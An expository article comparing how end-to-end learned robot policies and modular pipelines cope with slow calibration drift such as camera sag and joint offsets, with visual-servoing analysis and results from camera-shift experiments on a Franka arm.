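# Are end-to-end learned robot policies more brittle to slow drift than modular pipelines?

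## The claim, the reply and what slow drift is

Over months and years of use, a robot's cameras shift in their mounts, gears wear, joint sensors drift from their true zero, lamps fade, and surfaces get dirty or polished. Two broad designs of control software handle these changes differently. A modular pipeline has separate parts for perception, state estimation, planning and control, which pass defined quantities, such as an object's position, from one to the next. An end-to-end policy is a single learned network that turns sensor readings, often together with an instruction in words, into motion commands, with no hand-specified quantities in between. Roboticists disagree about whether end-to-end policies are more brittle to slow drift than modular pipelines.

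Suppose a robot arm picks metal parts out of a bin for a year. Over that year, the bracket holding the camera above the bin sags by one degree.

Suppose a modular pipeline runs the arm. Its perception software finds a part in the image and works out where the part is relative to the camera. To convert that position into a target for the arm, the pipeline uses the camera extrinsics, which are the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot (for an arm, also called the hand-eye transform). Someone measured these at installation and stored them in a file. After the sag, the file still holds last year's orientation, so the computed position is off by about 17 mm for a part one metre from the camera, and the gripper closes beside the part. The pipeline raises no alarm unless an engineer has built one. But the wrong value is in a known file, so a technician can measure the orientation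 again and overwrite it.

Suppose an end-to-end policy controls the arm instead, and its developers trained it on demonstrations recorded when the bracket was new. Training fitted the network's weights to pairs of images and motions, and the camera's orientation affected every pair. After the bracket sags, each part appears slightly displaced in the image, and the arm may miss. It may also succeed, because the network keeps receiving new images as the arm moves and can steer the gripper toward the part once both are in view. If the arm does miss, no file holds the camera's orientation for someone to correct, so they have to bend the bracket back or record new demonstrations and retrain the network.

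### Two designs and the ground between them

Few working robots are purely end-to-end or purely classical. Robohub's *Visual navigation to objects in real homes* (2023) describes three ways for a robot to find an object, such as a toilet, in an unfamiliar home. The end-to-end version predicts actions directly from camera frames. The classical version builds a geometric map from depth sensors, explores the nearest unknown region and plans a path by explicit calculation. A third design, which the article calls modular learning, uses a learned network to label what the camera shows and projects the labels into a map. Another learned component then chooses where to explore, and a conventional planner drives the robot there. This design is still a modular pipeline because a map with a defined meaning passes between the parts, although two of those parts are learned.

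End-to-end systems mix learned and conventional parts just as much as modular ones do. The best-known end-to-end policies today are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which extend a pretrained vision-language model to output robot actions from images and an instruction. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form. The network receives an image, the instruction and some proprioception (the robot's readings of its own joint angles, speeds and forces). It outputs a small displacement and rotation of the gripper in the coordinate frame of the robot's base. A conventional controller then uses a geometric model of the arm to convert that output into joint angles.

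This controller has its own calibration parameters. A calibration parameter is a number that relates a sensor or joint reading to the physical world, such as a camera's position or a joint's zero offset. In a typical VLA, then, the camera's pose is hidden in the weights, but the joint offsets are explicit and a technician can correct them as on any other arm. Whether a particular drift is hidden depends on where it enters the system, and calling the whole system "end-to-end" or "modular" is a poor guide to that.

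Li and colleagues' own system falls between an end-to-end policy and a modular pipeline. Their single trained network outputs a motion in the camera's frame and, separately, an estimate of the hand-eye transform, a calibration parameter that an end-to-end policy would leave implicit in its weights. A fixed formula then combines the motion and the transform.

### What counts as slow drift

ISO 9283, the test standard for industrial robots titled *Manipulating industrial robots* (1998), lists "drift of pose characteristics" among the properties to measure. *Influence of Drift on Robot Repeatability and Its Compensation* (Vocetka, Bobovský and colleagues, 2021) paraphrases the standard's definition as a shift of position in time. The argument over learned policies requires a broader definition, in which drift is a persistent change in the robot or its surroundings that accumulates over days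 to years, whether in a bracket, a gear or a lamp.

Slow drift differs from noise because noise largely averages out. *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026) plots an example of noise in the relative angles of two cameras 1.2 metres apart on a car at highway speed. The angles vary significantly from one frame to the next as the road and engine shake the mounts. Averaging doesn't remove drift. If a camera sags, it shifts every pick in the same direction, so the mean of a thousand picks is as wrong as any single pick.

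Slow drift also differs from a sudden fault. *Kalib* (2024), which presents a quick hand-eye calibration method, mentions robots that collide with their own cameras or tripods. An operator can notice when such a collision happens and connect later failures to it. A move to a new building is also easy to notice, and people expect to set the robot up again there. Slow drift involves no such noticeable event, which is much of the reason for treating it separately.

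Heat fits the definition poorly because an arm warms up within hours and cools overnight, so the error lasts through a shift but doesn't accumulate from month to month. It is still relevant, partly because seasons and workloads change the average temperature and partly because metrologists have measured it better than any other source.

### How large real drift is

Fleet figures for camera drift are hard to find, but *RoboCap* (Ali, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful one. It describes a 250-gram cap with six cameras that records people's hands at work, as training data for robots. Each cap gets its own factory calibration, but in the field, mechanical and thermal stress turn the cameras relative to one another by 0.2 to 1.1 degrees, with a median of about 0.5. This biases depth estimates by one to two centimetres at the distances where hands work. The figure may overstate the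 drift of a fixed mount, because people put the cap on and take it off. However, a robot's mount is subject to vibration and occasional collisions.

Fixed indoor cameras can stay much steadier. *Commissioning and clinical outcome assessment of a novel surface-guided radiation therapy (SGRT)* (2026) reports that as camera pods used to help position radiotherapy patients changed temperature, the measured position of a calibration plate shifted by at most 0.4 mm in distance and 0.1 mm sideways. The bracket that sags by one degree is therefore a severe but not unrealistic case.

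Experiments routinely test much larger shifts than this. Li and colleagues rotate their test cameras by 5, 10 and 15 degrees and say this range covers typical disturbances in daily operation, including sensor drift. *Online Target-less Radar-LiDAR-Camera Extrinsic Calibration via Joint Optimization* (2026) simulates "calibration drift" with random errors of up to 5 degrees and half a metre. A half-metre shift comes from somebody remounting a sensor, not from slow drift. Five degrees is ten times the median in the hat fleet and fifteen is thirty times, so a collapse at fifteen degrees doesn't show what would happen at half a degree.

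In the arm itself, joint zero offsets matter most. These are the stored constants that relate each joint encoder's angle reading to the arm's real geometry. Van Wyk, Falco and Cheok (2019), in *Efficiently Improving and Quantifying Robot Accuracy In Situ*, cite research that attributes more than 90 percent of an arm's positional inaccuracy to these offsets. After they re-zeroed a seven-joint KUKA arm by its maker's method, lining up scales on the joints by eye, the gripper end was still off by several millimetres on average and by 10 mm at worst. According to the documentation for Universal Robots' *ur_calibration*, a software package that reads out an arm's factory calibration, leaving that calibration out can cause errors on the order of centimetres. These figures show how much error wrong constants can cause, but not how quickly correct ones become wrong in service. Van Wyk and colleagues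 do add that manufacturers encourage customers to re-zero periodically because of drift and wear.

These errors do not fall equally on the two designs. Roboticists distinguish repeatability, how closely an arm returns to the same spot, from absolute accuracy, how closely it reaches a spot given in coordinates. *Modeling and Parameter Identification of a 3D Measurement System* puts the first at about 0.01 mm for industrial arms and the second at about 1 mm without calibration. A policy that learned from demonstrations on the same arm can live with a constant error of several millimetres, because the demonstrations contain the same error. Only change after training hurts it. A pipeline that converts a camera measurement into arm coordinates depends on absolute accuracy from the first day. (The policy loses this advantage once its developers copy it to a second arm with different offsets.)

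Wear also increases backlash, the play between gear teeth, and changes friction. *Suitability of UR5 Robot for Robotic 3D Printing* (2024) lists long operation and worn moving parts as sources of accumulating position error. *RoboCT*, a survey of X-ray scanners carried by pairs of robot arms, cites work on an ABB arm in which a combined model of geometry, heat and backlash cut the error from 1.53 mm to 0.07 mm. Friction changes by larger proportions, and *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots* (Bauer, Neher and colleagues, 2026) cites a change of 40 to 60 percent in friction parameters over a temperature difference of 50 kelvin. A position controller measures the joint angle and corrects for much of this, but a policy that commands torques directly has no such controller beneath it.

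Heat alone accounts for tenths of a millimetre of drift. Bauer and colleagues cite an error of 0.441 mm at the tool of one ABB arm. They also cite 0.0006 degrees per kelvin for a single joint, which means that a ten-kelvin change shifts a point one metre away by about 0.1 mm. *Cost effective metrological evaluation and statistical modeling* reports that repeated positions scattered by 0.27 mm on a FANUC arm and 0.15 mm on a KUKA, but by less than 0.005 mm on both after four hours of warm-up. Vocetka and colleagues warn that temperature changes can worsen a rated repeatability of 0.025 mm by up to a factor of ten. *Flexible positioning of a large area detector using an industrial robot* reports a drift near the low end of the range: a stationary arm holding an X-ray detector with its brakes on drifted vertically by about 10 micrometres in twelve hours.

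By these figures, a camera misaligned by half a degree can put a gripper about fifty times as far off target as a warm gearbox can. The heat hardly matters for a task with a centimetre of clearance, but it does matter for pushing a pin into a tight hole.

Changes in lighting and surfaces are hard to quantify this way. A fading lamp changes pixel values and a worn conveyor belt changes colour and grip, none of which is measured in millimetres. The tests in ISO's list cover poses, paths, speeds and stiffness, but not light or floors. There is therefore much less evidence for judging whether a lighting experiment is realistic than for judging a camera experiment.

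### The claim

The argument that end-to-end policies are more brittle to slow drift holds only if learned policies absorb assumptions about calibration and surroundings, modular systems expose those assumptions, and people or software correct the ones that are exposed.

Li and colleagues explain how a learned policy absorbs the hand-eye transform. The network receives images from the camera's point of view but must output motion in the frame of the robot's base. The hand-eye transform connects the two, and because it is not among the inputs, training can only fit it into the weights, mixed in with everything else the network has learned. The same reasoning applies to anything else that stayed constant in the training data, such as the lamp, the colour of the belt or the grip of the rubber pads. Each becomes an assumption that nobody wrote down. Sometimes it becomes a shortcut, a cue such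 as a shadow that always fell to the left of the part, which predicts the right action in the training data but not after conditions change.

A pipeline, by contrast, stores the camera's pose as an explicit value that software can test. *Efficient Extrinsic Calibration of Multi-Sensor 3D LiDAR Systems for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) does this for laser scanners on vehicles. It starts from carefully optimised sensor poses and keeps checking them on the road, since wind, changing loads and wear can move a sensor. Such checks use residuals, the differences between the sensor readings a model predicts and the actual readings.

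But a pipeline exposes only what its designers thought to make a parameter. If it includes a learned object detector, the detector's assumptions about lighting are as implicit as a VLA's. Even when a parameter is explicit, people tend to assume it stays constant without checking. *Optomechanical industrial-level camera modifications for repeatable thermal image drift* calls constant parameters the key assumption behind camera calibration and identifies temperature as the main reason that assumption fails.

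Drift can be corrected. Ali and colleagues re-estimate their cameras' rotations once per recording session from ordinary footage, with no calibration target. This is online calibration, which means re-estimating calibration parameters from ordinary sensor data while a device works. They accept a correction only if it reduces the error on data held back from the fit and stays within about one degree of the factory value. Vocetka and colleagues fitted temperature sensors to an ABB arm, used the readings to predict its thermal error, and reduced the effect of drift by up to 89.9 percent.

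Such guards exist because software that can correct a parameter can also make it worse. *When Do Learned Priors Help Visual Inertial Estimation?* (2026), a study of motion tracking with a camera and inertial sensors, started with an accurate calibration and let the software keep updating it. The updating did not necessarily help.

### The reply

Defenders of end-to-end policies can accept that the assumptions are stored in the weights but deny that this does much harm. They argue that varied training data covers the drift, that feedback cancels what remains, and that modular systems are often not recalibrated in practice.

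If the training images came from many camera positions and lighting conditions, a camera that sags by half a degree still produces views within the range the network was trained on. In simulation, Li and colleagues found that an ordinary VLA did better from new viewpoints when its training viewpoints were closer together. Developers who train in simulation can apply the same idea to the robot's body through dynamics randomization, which varies masses, friction, motor gains and delays so that the policy works across the whole range. The argument holds only if the data varied in the direction of the drift. For example, a thousand demonstrations with different objects include no examples of camera sag if they were all recorded from one rigidly mounted camera.

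The feedback argument concerns closed-loop control, in which a robot keeps measuring the remaining error and correcting it, whereas open-loop control executes a plan without looking again. An arm that looks again after each short movement only needs to move in roughly the right direction each time. Li and colleagues use this to argue that their closed loop can tolerate errors of more than nine degrees in their network's estimate of the camera's orientation.

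But modular pipelines can use feedback too. The pipeline with the sagging bracket missed because it sensed the scene only once before reaching, and its engineers could have had it sense the scene again. Comparing a closed-loop learned policy with an open-loop pipeline therefore tests the effect of feedback more than the effect of learning. Correcting errors through feedback also takes time. Van Wyk and colleagues recall experiments on putting a peg into a hole whose assumed position was slightly wrong. Force control got the peg in, but under every strategy the task took longer as the position error grew.

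There is plenty of evidence that recalibration is neglected. *Kalib* describes household users as often unwilling, and even unable, to carry out a strict calibration. According to *Automatic Eye-in-Hand Calibration using EKF* (2022), conventional procedures estimate the camera's pose before deployment and do not update it during use. *Continuous hand-eye calibration using 3D points* (2020) calls the usual routine "time-consuming and fiddly" and notes that mobile robots tend to lose their calibration through vibration. Van Wyk and colleagues report that some arm manufacturers give customers no way to re-zero the joints on site. *Beyond Model Accuracy*, an article in the trade magazine Vision Systems Design, adds that a small shift in one camera can force engineers to recalibrate the entire perception stack.

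Most of these remarks come from people offering an easier method, who have reason to stress how tedious the old one is, and they are impressions rather than counts of neglected robots. They also apply more to homes than to factories. A factory with a maintenance crew can follow a manual such as *Maintenance*, from the 3D camera maker Zivid, which advises a check once or twice a year, but a family with a household robot probably won't.

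The claim and the reply are mostly compatible. A policy can encode the camera's pose in its weights and still pick parts well after the camera sags slightly. The two directly conflict only over whether people correct the parameters that a modular system exposes, which depends on maintenance habits as much as on software.

### Three meanings of "brittle"

The two sides also mean different things by "brittle". Tolerance is how much performance drops per unit of drift, such as how many more picks fail for each degree of sag. Detectability is whether a person or a monitoring system can catch the drift before tasks fail. Repairability is how much work it takes to correct the problem, which may be a fresh measurement or a new round of demonstrations and training. Varied data and feedback affect tolerance, while the complaint about hidden assumptions mostly concerns detectability and repairability.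 A learned policy could therefore tolerate drift better than a modular pipeline but still make it harder to detect and repair.

This could easily happen with the arm over the bin. An open-loop pipeline might start dropping parts at half a degree and return to full performance as soon as a technician updates one file, while a closed-loop policy might keep picking through the full degree and then need retraining. Which one to call brittle depends on how much a dropped part costs and who is available to fix the system.

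Exposure does not guarantee that anyone will notice drift early, either. Zivid recommends that users watch for mispicks and then check the camera, but users can count mispicks just as well with an end-to-end policy. A modular pipeline gives earlier warning only if someone has built a monitor and someone reads it.

Tolerance to drift can make the drift harder to detect. Feedback that corrects for the first degree of sag also prevents the failed picks that would have led someone to inspect the bracket, so the screws keep loosening.

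## How a calibration error becomes a motion error

When a robot senses once and then moves, a wrong calibration parameter puts the gripper off target by an amount that simple geometry can predict. When the robot keeps comparing the gripper and target in the image as it moves, most of that error disappears. Both learned and modular systems can work either way, so this difference directly affects how much calibration error each can tolerate.

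### One look, then a move

The pipeline that runs the arm over the bin converts a part's position p, in the camera's coordinates, into a target q in the coordinates of the robot's base:

q = Rp + t

Here the camera extrinsics are R, the rotation that gives the camera's orientation, and t, its position. If the camera tilts and the stored R stays the same, q is wrong by roughly the distance to the part times the tilt in radians. One degree is 0.01745 radians, so a one-degree tilt causes the sagging bracket's 17 mm error at one metre and about 35 mm at two. If the camera slides 1 mm in its bracket, the error in t shifts every target by 1 mm at any distance. A twist about the viewing axis does the least harm, since one degree leaves a part at the centre of the image where it was and misplaces a part 200 mm from the centre by 3.5 mm.

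The same rule applies to joints. A shoulder offset of 0.1 degrees puts the gripper 1.4 mm off at a reach of 0.8 metres, and an elbow offset of the same size, 0.4 metres from the gripper, adds 0.7 mm. Each joint's feedback controller can't correct these offsets, because it corrects only errors that show up in its encoder reading. It drives that reading to the commanded angle, but the reading is wrong, so the joint settles at the wrong angle.

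The last link in the chain is the robot's stored position of its tool tip relative to its wrist. *End-to-end system accuracy test*, the camera maker Basler's procedure for checking hand-eye calibration, warns that even small offsets in this position can significantly affect the result. To check for them, the user brings the tip close to a fixed point and turns the tool about its own axis. If the tip traces a circle, the stored position is wrong.

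These errors add up along the pipeline. A camera that is half a degree out misplaces an object one metre away by 8.7 mm. The two joint offsets above contribute 1.4 and 0.7 mm, and the tool tip may be 1 mm from its stored position. If all four errors point the same way, the gripper misses by 11.8 mm. If they point in unrelated directions, a typical miss is the square root of the sum of their squares, 8.9 mm. In both cases the camera accounts for most of the miss, and no later module reduces it, because each one computes as if its input were exact.

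Adding a fixed offset to every target corrects such a miss at only one spot. The shoulder's error grows with reach and changes direction as the arm swings, so an offset tuned at one corner of the bin can make picks at the opposite corner worse.

Errors in explicit parameters can also cancel, so correcting one parameter alone, though easy, can make the arm less accurate. Suppose the base joint, which turns the whole arm about a vertical axis, has a zero offset of 0.1 degrees when a technician calibrates the camera using the arm's own reported positions. The calibration then includes that offset in the camera's stored orientation. Both values are wrong, but the arm picks accurately. If someone later re-zeroes the joint without repeating the camera calibration, the arm starts to miss by 1.4 mm at 0.8 metres.

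### Closing the loop through the image

Now suppose the gripper and the part both appear in the overhead camera's image, and the robot moves to shrink the gap between them. To keep the mathematics short, assume all motion is in a plane parallel to the image.

Let e be the gap, an arrow from the part to the gripper as they appear in the image, scaled to millimetres. The robot should move so that e shrinks at a rate proportional to its own length, which means ė = −λe. The dot stands for the rate of change over time. The number λ, called the gain, sets how briskly the robot responds; at λ = 2 per second, a gap of 10 mm closes at 20 mm per second. To produce this motion, the robot has to convert a direction in the image into a direction in its own base coordinates, and for that it uses the stored camera orientation. If the camera has twisted by an angle θ since calibration, every movement comes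 out turned by θ:

ė = −λR(θ)e

R(θ) is the matrix that turns an arrow by θ without changing its length. What matters is whether the gap still shrinks, and the squared length of e gives the answer. Its rate of change is 2e·ė, where the dot between the arrows is the scalar product, and substituting the equation above gives −2λ e·R(θ)e. The arrows e and R(θ)e have the same length and stand at an angle θ to each other, so their scalar product is |e|² cos θ. Therefore

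|e(t)| = |e(0)| exp(−λ cos θ · t)

The gap shrinks at the rate λ cos θ instead of λ, and still closes for any θ between −90 and 90 degrees. At 5 degrees the cosine is 0.996, so the error slows the approach by only 0.4 percent. With a gain λ of 2 per second, a gap of 200 mm shrinks to 1 mm in 2.66 seconds instead of 2.65. At 90 degrees the gripper circles the part without getting closer, and beyond 90 degrees it spirals away.

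A tilt, such as one caused by the sagging bracket, is even less of a problem because it shifts the gripper and the part together in the image and barely changes the gap between them.

The calculation assumes that the robot corrects continuously, but real robots take an image, move, then take another image. If the robot tries to cover the whole gap in one move, the remaining gap is 2 sin(θ/2) times the original gap. The table gives the results for a starting gap of 200 mm.

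| Error in the camera's orientation | Slowing of a continuous loop | Gap left after one full move | Gap left after a second look and move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 0.004% | 1.7 mm | 0.02 mm |
| 1° | 0.02% | 3.5 mm | 0.06 mm |
| 5° | 0.4% | 17 mm | 1.5 mm |
| 15° | 3.4% | 52 mm | 14 mm |
| 60° | 50% | 200 mm | 200 mm |

At the half-degree drifts that the camera caps showed in the field, one extra image lets the robot close nearly all of the remaining gap. The bottom row shows that the 90-degree limit applies only to continuous correction, since a robot that moves the full distance after each image makes no progress at 60 degrees. Smaller steps recover some of the margin, because a robot that covers a fraction α of the gap per image still shrinks the gap as long as α is less than 2 cos θ.

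The calibration error still affects the path. Every movement is slightly rotated, so the gripper follows a shallow curve. With an error of 5 degrees and a start 200 mm from the target, the curve departs from the straight line by about 6 mm at most. This is harmless in open space but could cause a collision close to the wall of a bin.

Joint offsets also largely cancel out. The image shows the gripper's actual position, so the robot keeps moving until the gripper reaches the part, even if the encoder readings are off. An offset of a tenth of a degree only rotates the direction of each movement by a similar amount, which has little effect, as the table shows.

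### From the plane to six dimensions

Roboticists call this method visual servoing and have studied it for decades. Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke (2016), in *Visual Servoing*, a handbook chapter, give the general form, in which a camera can move and turn in all six possible ways. The error e is now a list of differences between visual features, such as the image coordinates of an object's corners, and the values those features should have at the goal. A matrix L, the interaction matrix, describes how the features change when the camera moves. The robot never knows L exactly, since it depends on the camera's internal parameters and on the distance to each point. The controller therefore uses an approximate inverse, written here as K, and the gap changes as

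ė = −λLKe

With perfect knowledge, LK would be the identity matrix and the error e would shrink straight to zero. Otherwise, the error is still certain to shrink to zero if LK is positive definite, meaning that LKe points less than 90 degrees from e for every nonzero e. In the planar example, LK is R(θ), so the condition becomes cos θ > 0.

In six dimensions, there is no equally simple limit in degrees. Chaumette and colleagues say only that the condition holds if the approximations are "not too coarse", and only when there are exactly as many feature values as directions of motion. Three points give six values, but they look the same from four different camera positions, so engineers usually track more points. Four points give eight values, but the robot can move in only six ways, so some combinations of errors produce no motion and the robot can stop while the image is still wrong. The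 chapter includes an example of a camera stopping far from its goal this way.

In that case, theory guarantees only local convergence, meaning that the loop converges if it starts close enough to the goal. Nobody has worked out in general how close is close enough, though the chapter calls the region of convergence "surprisingly quite large in practice". Malis and Chaumette likewise note that the controllers are generally robust to calibration errors in experiments, especially when the camera doesn't start too far from its goal.

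Large rotations also cause trouble, even with perfect calibration. If the target appears turned by 180 degrees about the viewing axis, a standard controller backs the camera away and never turns it. The known failures of visual servoing thus come mostly from long or awkward approaches to the target, and a small drift in the camera's mount adds little to them.

Some designs can be proven to tolerate certain calibration errors. In 2½-D visual servoing, the controller combines a point's image position and relative depth with an estimate of how far the camera must turn. *2D 1/2 visual servoing stability analysis with respect to camera calibration errors* derives the exact conditions under which this scheme converges locally despite a badly calibrated camera, and proposes sufficient conditions for convergence from anywhere. *Robust Visual Servoing based on Relative Orientation* credits earlier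 work on roughly calibrated stereo cameras with showing that image-based methods can be provably insensitive to calibration parameters. These geometric results assume that the software finds the right features in the image, so they don't cover a faded lamp or a dirty lens that makes it find the wrong ones.

### Image-based and position-based servoing

Seeing the part repeatedly is not enough. *A Tutorial on Visual Servo Control* (Hutchinson, Hager and Corke, 1996) divides visual servoing into two major classes, which calibration errors affect differently. Image-based servoing measures the error directly in the image, as in the planar example. Position-based servoing estimates positions in three-dimensional space from the image, then measures the error there.

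In an image-based scheme, rough estimates of three-dimensional quantities disturb the robot's path but not its final position, provided that the loop stays stable (Chaumette and Hutchinson, 2006). In a position-based scheme, the same estimates enter the error that the controller tries to reduce, so they also affect the final position. *Visual Servo Control Part I* also shows that four points on a flat surface can look almost identical from two clearly different camera positions. When a pose is estimated from one image, a tiny error in locating the points can therefore cause a large error in the pose.

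Suppose the pipeline for the arm over the bin locates the part thirty times a second, converts each result into base coordinates with the outdated extrinsics, and takes the gripper's position from the joint encoders. Despite these frequent updates, the gripper stops 17 mm from the part, because every conversion contains the same error. If the software also located the gripper through the camera, both positions would be wrong by nearly the same amount, and the difference between them would be nearly right. Chaumette and colleagues say that a coarse estimate of a fixed camera's position relative to the base is usually sufficient when its images serve as the error signal.

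The effect of a calibration error also depends on how the engineer specifies the goal. If the engineer calculates what the image should look like at the goal, errors in the camera's internal parameters enter the calculation. If the engineer moves the robot to the goal and records the image there, those errors cancel out. According to Chaumette and colleagues, this holds even for position-based servoing, because the software makes the same wrong estimate of the pose at the goal as it did during teaching. The demonstrations used to train an end-to-end policy have a similar advantage, because they record successful outcomes through the robot's own camera.

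A recorded goal protects only against errors that were present when it was recorded. Suppose the camera sits on the robot's wrist and its mount sags by one degree after teaching. The controller still brings the camera back to the recorded view, but the gripper has moved relative to the camera. If the fingertips are 300 mm from the lens, they stop about 5 mm off target, even though the controller measures no remaining error. A controller that measured the gap between the visible fingertips and the part would avoid the problem, but the fingers or the part may block the view just before contact.

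Calibration errors also matter again when the target moves. If the target's motion would widen the gap at a rate b, Chaumette and colleagues show that a simple loop settles at a lag of b/λ, where λ is the gain. On a conveyor moving at 50 mm per second, a gain of 2 per second leaves the gripper 25 mm behind. A higher gain reduces the lag but can make the robot unstable. The engineer can instead add the conveyor's speed to the command, but the robot then has to convert that speed into its own coordinates. If the camera's orientation is wrong by 5 degrees, a lag of about 2 mm remains for as long as the belt runs.

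### What a learned policy does with the image

Because an end-to-end policy receives image after image, it can work as an image-based servo, and some learned systems do. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning and Large-Scale Data* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to predict whether a given gripper movement would end in a successful grasp, using more than 800,000 grasp attempts made by between 6 and 14 arms over two months. The arms began with identical hardware settings, but their cameras sat in slightly different places and their fingers wore unevenly.

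To control an arm, their system tries out movements on the network. It samples 64 candidates, keeps the 6 with the highest predicted success, draws new candidates around those, and repeats this for three rounds in all. The arm starts along the best movement, and the system then begins again with a new image, two to five times a second. The gripper closes when staying put looks at least 90 percent as promising as the best movement. If staying put looks less than half as promising, the gripper rises so that it can reposition above the objects. (The search and these two rules are hand-written, so the system is not end-to-end in the strict sense.)

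The network receives the candidate movements in the robot's coordinates but no information about where the camera is, so it has to judge from the image where the gripper is relative to the objects. Levine and colleagues say that cameras and fingers varied too much for accurate open-loop prediction, and that the system succeeds because it observes the outcome of each movement and corrects the next one. This is an example of the cosine argument, since moving the gripper in roughly the right direction is enough if the network can keep adjusting it.

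Other policies may reach the same training performance differently. If the camera never moved during the demonstrations, a part at a given pixel was always at the same place relative to the base. A network can memorise that correspondence, work out the target's position in base coordinates and use proprioception to steer the gripper there, without using the gripper's appearance in the image. This is position-based servoing with the extrinsics encoded in the weights. After a one-degree sag, it misses by the same 17 mm as the open-loop pipeline, however many images it receives.

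Li and colleagues say that standard VLAs absorb the hand-eye transform through such memorisation. Their analysis also shows that when a policy outputs small displacements, converting them from the camera's frame to the base frame involves only the camera's rotation, not its position. A policy that outputs absolute positions in the base frame depends on both.

A network can also mix the two strategies. In a simplified model, a fraction w of each correction comes from the memorised position and the rest from the visible gap. The gripper comes to rest where the two parts cancel, missing the target by w times the memorised position's error. If w is one half, a one-degree sag at one metre produces a miss of about 9 mm. Giving the policy more time or more images won't bring the gripper any closer, even though the policy looks as if it has some natural tolerance to drift.

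An engineer can't infer w from the architecture, because the same network could end up at either extreme depending on its training data. They could estimate it by experiment, for instance by adding 10 mm to the gripper position that proprioception reports. A policy that relies only on the image would still finish at the part, while one that relies only on memorised coordinates would finish 10 mm away. An error of 4 mm would suggest a mixture. Real networks aren't this linear, so the result would be only a rough estimate for one spot in the workspace.

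Measured failures are harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues turned the camera by 15 degrees, the success rates of the standard VLAs they tested collapsed, though the cosine rule predicts a loss of only 3.4 percent in speed. Those policies evidently didn't behave like ideal visual servos. Memorised coordinates would explain the collapse, but so would a simpler fault. The cosine rule assumes that the gap is measured correctly, and the network may have misread the unfamiliar images, because the researchers swung the camera around the robot's base, which changed the whole view.

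### Long action chunks

Many recent policies output several future movements from each image, a sequence called an action chunk. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before a new image affects its motion. During that time the policy is open loop with respect to the scene, so the joints still follow their commands closely, but the robot doesn't check the gripper's position relative to the part.

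How far the gripper misses depends on how far it travels after the last image the policy uses. If one chunk covers the whole 200 mm approach and the policy's direction is off by 5 degrees, the gripper ends up 17 mm from the part, as in the table. If the policy takes a new image 50 mm before contact, the miss falls to about 4 mm, or to less than 1 mm if the direction is off by only 1 degree. With the controller that Levine and colleagues built, a gripper moving at 100 mm per second would travel 20 to 50 mm between decisions, so the miss caused by a small drift would be within the tolerance of an ordinary grasp.

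Operators can often change the length of the chunk that a robot executes without having to retrain the policy. The same weights can therefore tolerate different amounts of camera drift on two robots that differ only in this setting. If a test report omits the setting, readers can't tell how much of a failure came from the policy and how much from the long gap between camera observations.

### Architecture and feedback are separate choices

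Part of the supposed difference between learned policies and modular pipelines is therefore a difference between closed-loop and open-loop control. Visual servoing is closed-loop but modular. One part extracts features, another compares them with the goal, and a third uses an explicit matrix to convert the difference into motion. An engineer could add it as a final stage for the arm over the bin. The existing pipeline would bring the gripper to within a few centimetres, and the servo would close the remaining gap. This combined pipeline would tolerate the sagging bracket about as well as a good closed-loop policy, and a technician could still correct its extrinsics.

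This isn't always practical, because classical servoing needs features that the software can find reliably and match to the right features in the goal image. Chaumette and colleagues note that a wrong match leads to a wrong final position and that matching is hardest in the first image, when the robot may still be far away. Classical servoing is poorly suited to loose metal parts in a bin, which are shiny and partly hide one another. A learned network doesn't need anyone to specify features, so it makes feedback available for tasks where hand-designed servoing is impractical. This advantage of learning concerns how easily engineers can obtain feedback, not how an end-to-end policy stores its calibration.

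To isolate the effect of architecture, an experiment has to give both systems the same camera, the same view of the gripper and the same number of observations per centimetre of travel. Otherwise, a policy that executes one long chunk of actions could do worse than a pipeline that ends with visual servoing simply because the policy gets fewer observations.

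## Experiments that move the camera

Researchers can measure tolerance to camera drift directly by training a policy, moving the camera and counting how many tasks the robot still completes. Most move the camera much further than slow drift would. One of the more detailed experiments on a real arm tested CamVLA, the system from Li and colleagues that outputs a motion in the camera's frame and an estimate of the hand-eye transform.

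The CamVLA experiments used a Franka arm and five household tasks, such as setting a basket upright, wiping a table and putting a cup in a bowl. Researchers recorded 100 demonstrations of each task from each of five camera positions. They used these to train two existing VLAs, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from Nvidia, each with and without CamVLA. For the tests, they moved each of three of the cameras around the robot's base by 5, 10 and 15 degrees. The policy received one camera's image and no information about where that camera was.

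| Success rate on the real arm | Trained view | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

Each percentage covers 300 attempts, 20 for every combination of task and camera. If all attempts were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval at 5 degrees would be about 2 to 18 points for π0's 10-point loss and about 5 to 20 for GR00T's 12.7-point loss. But attempts at the same task resemble one another, and π0's results varied a lot by task. After the 5-degree move, it did 23 points worse at wiping the table and 5 points better at pushing a cabbage. Treating the five tasks as the sample widens π0's interval to between a 3-point gain and a 23-point loss. GR00T did worse on all five tasks, and its interval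 on the same basis is a loss of 7 to 19 points. So a 5-degree move probably hurts performance, but the size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of two or more. The collapse at 15 degrees is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

### Moving in the camera's frame

Li and colleagues blame the hand-eye transform, which an ordinary VLA has to learn in its weights. Training from several cameras makes this harder because a leftward movement in the image corresponds to a different movement in base coordinates for each camera, so the training examples seem to conflict. CamVLA avoids the conflict by outputting movements in camera coordinates. A small added network estimates the transform and needs its true value only during training.

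Combining the two outputs takes a short calculation. Let R be the camera's orientation relative to the base and τ its position. A point at p in camera coordinates is at Rp + τ in base coordinates, so a movement from p₀ to p₁ becomes

(Rp₁ + τ) − (Rp₀ + τ) = R(p₁ − p₀)

The position τ appears twice and cancels. It also drops out when the gripper turns. If the gripper's orientation goes from Q₀ to Q₁ in the camera's frame, the turn in the base frame is RQ₁Q₀ᵀRᵀ. This is the same turn, with R converting its axis to base coordinates.

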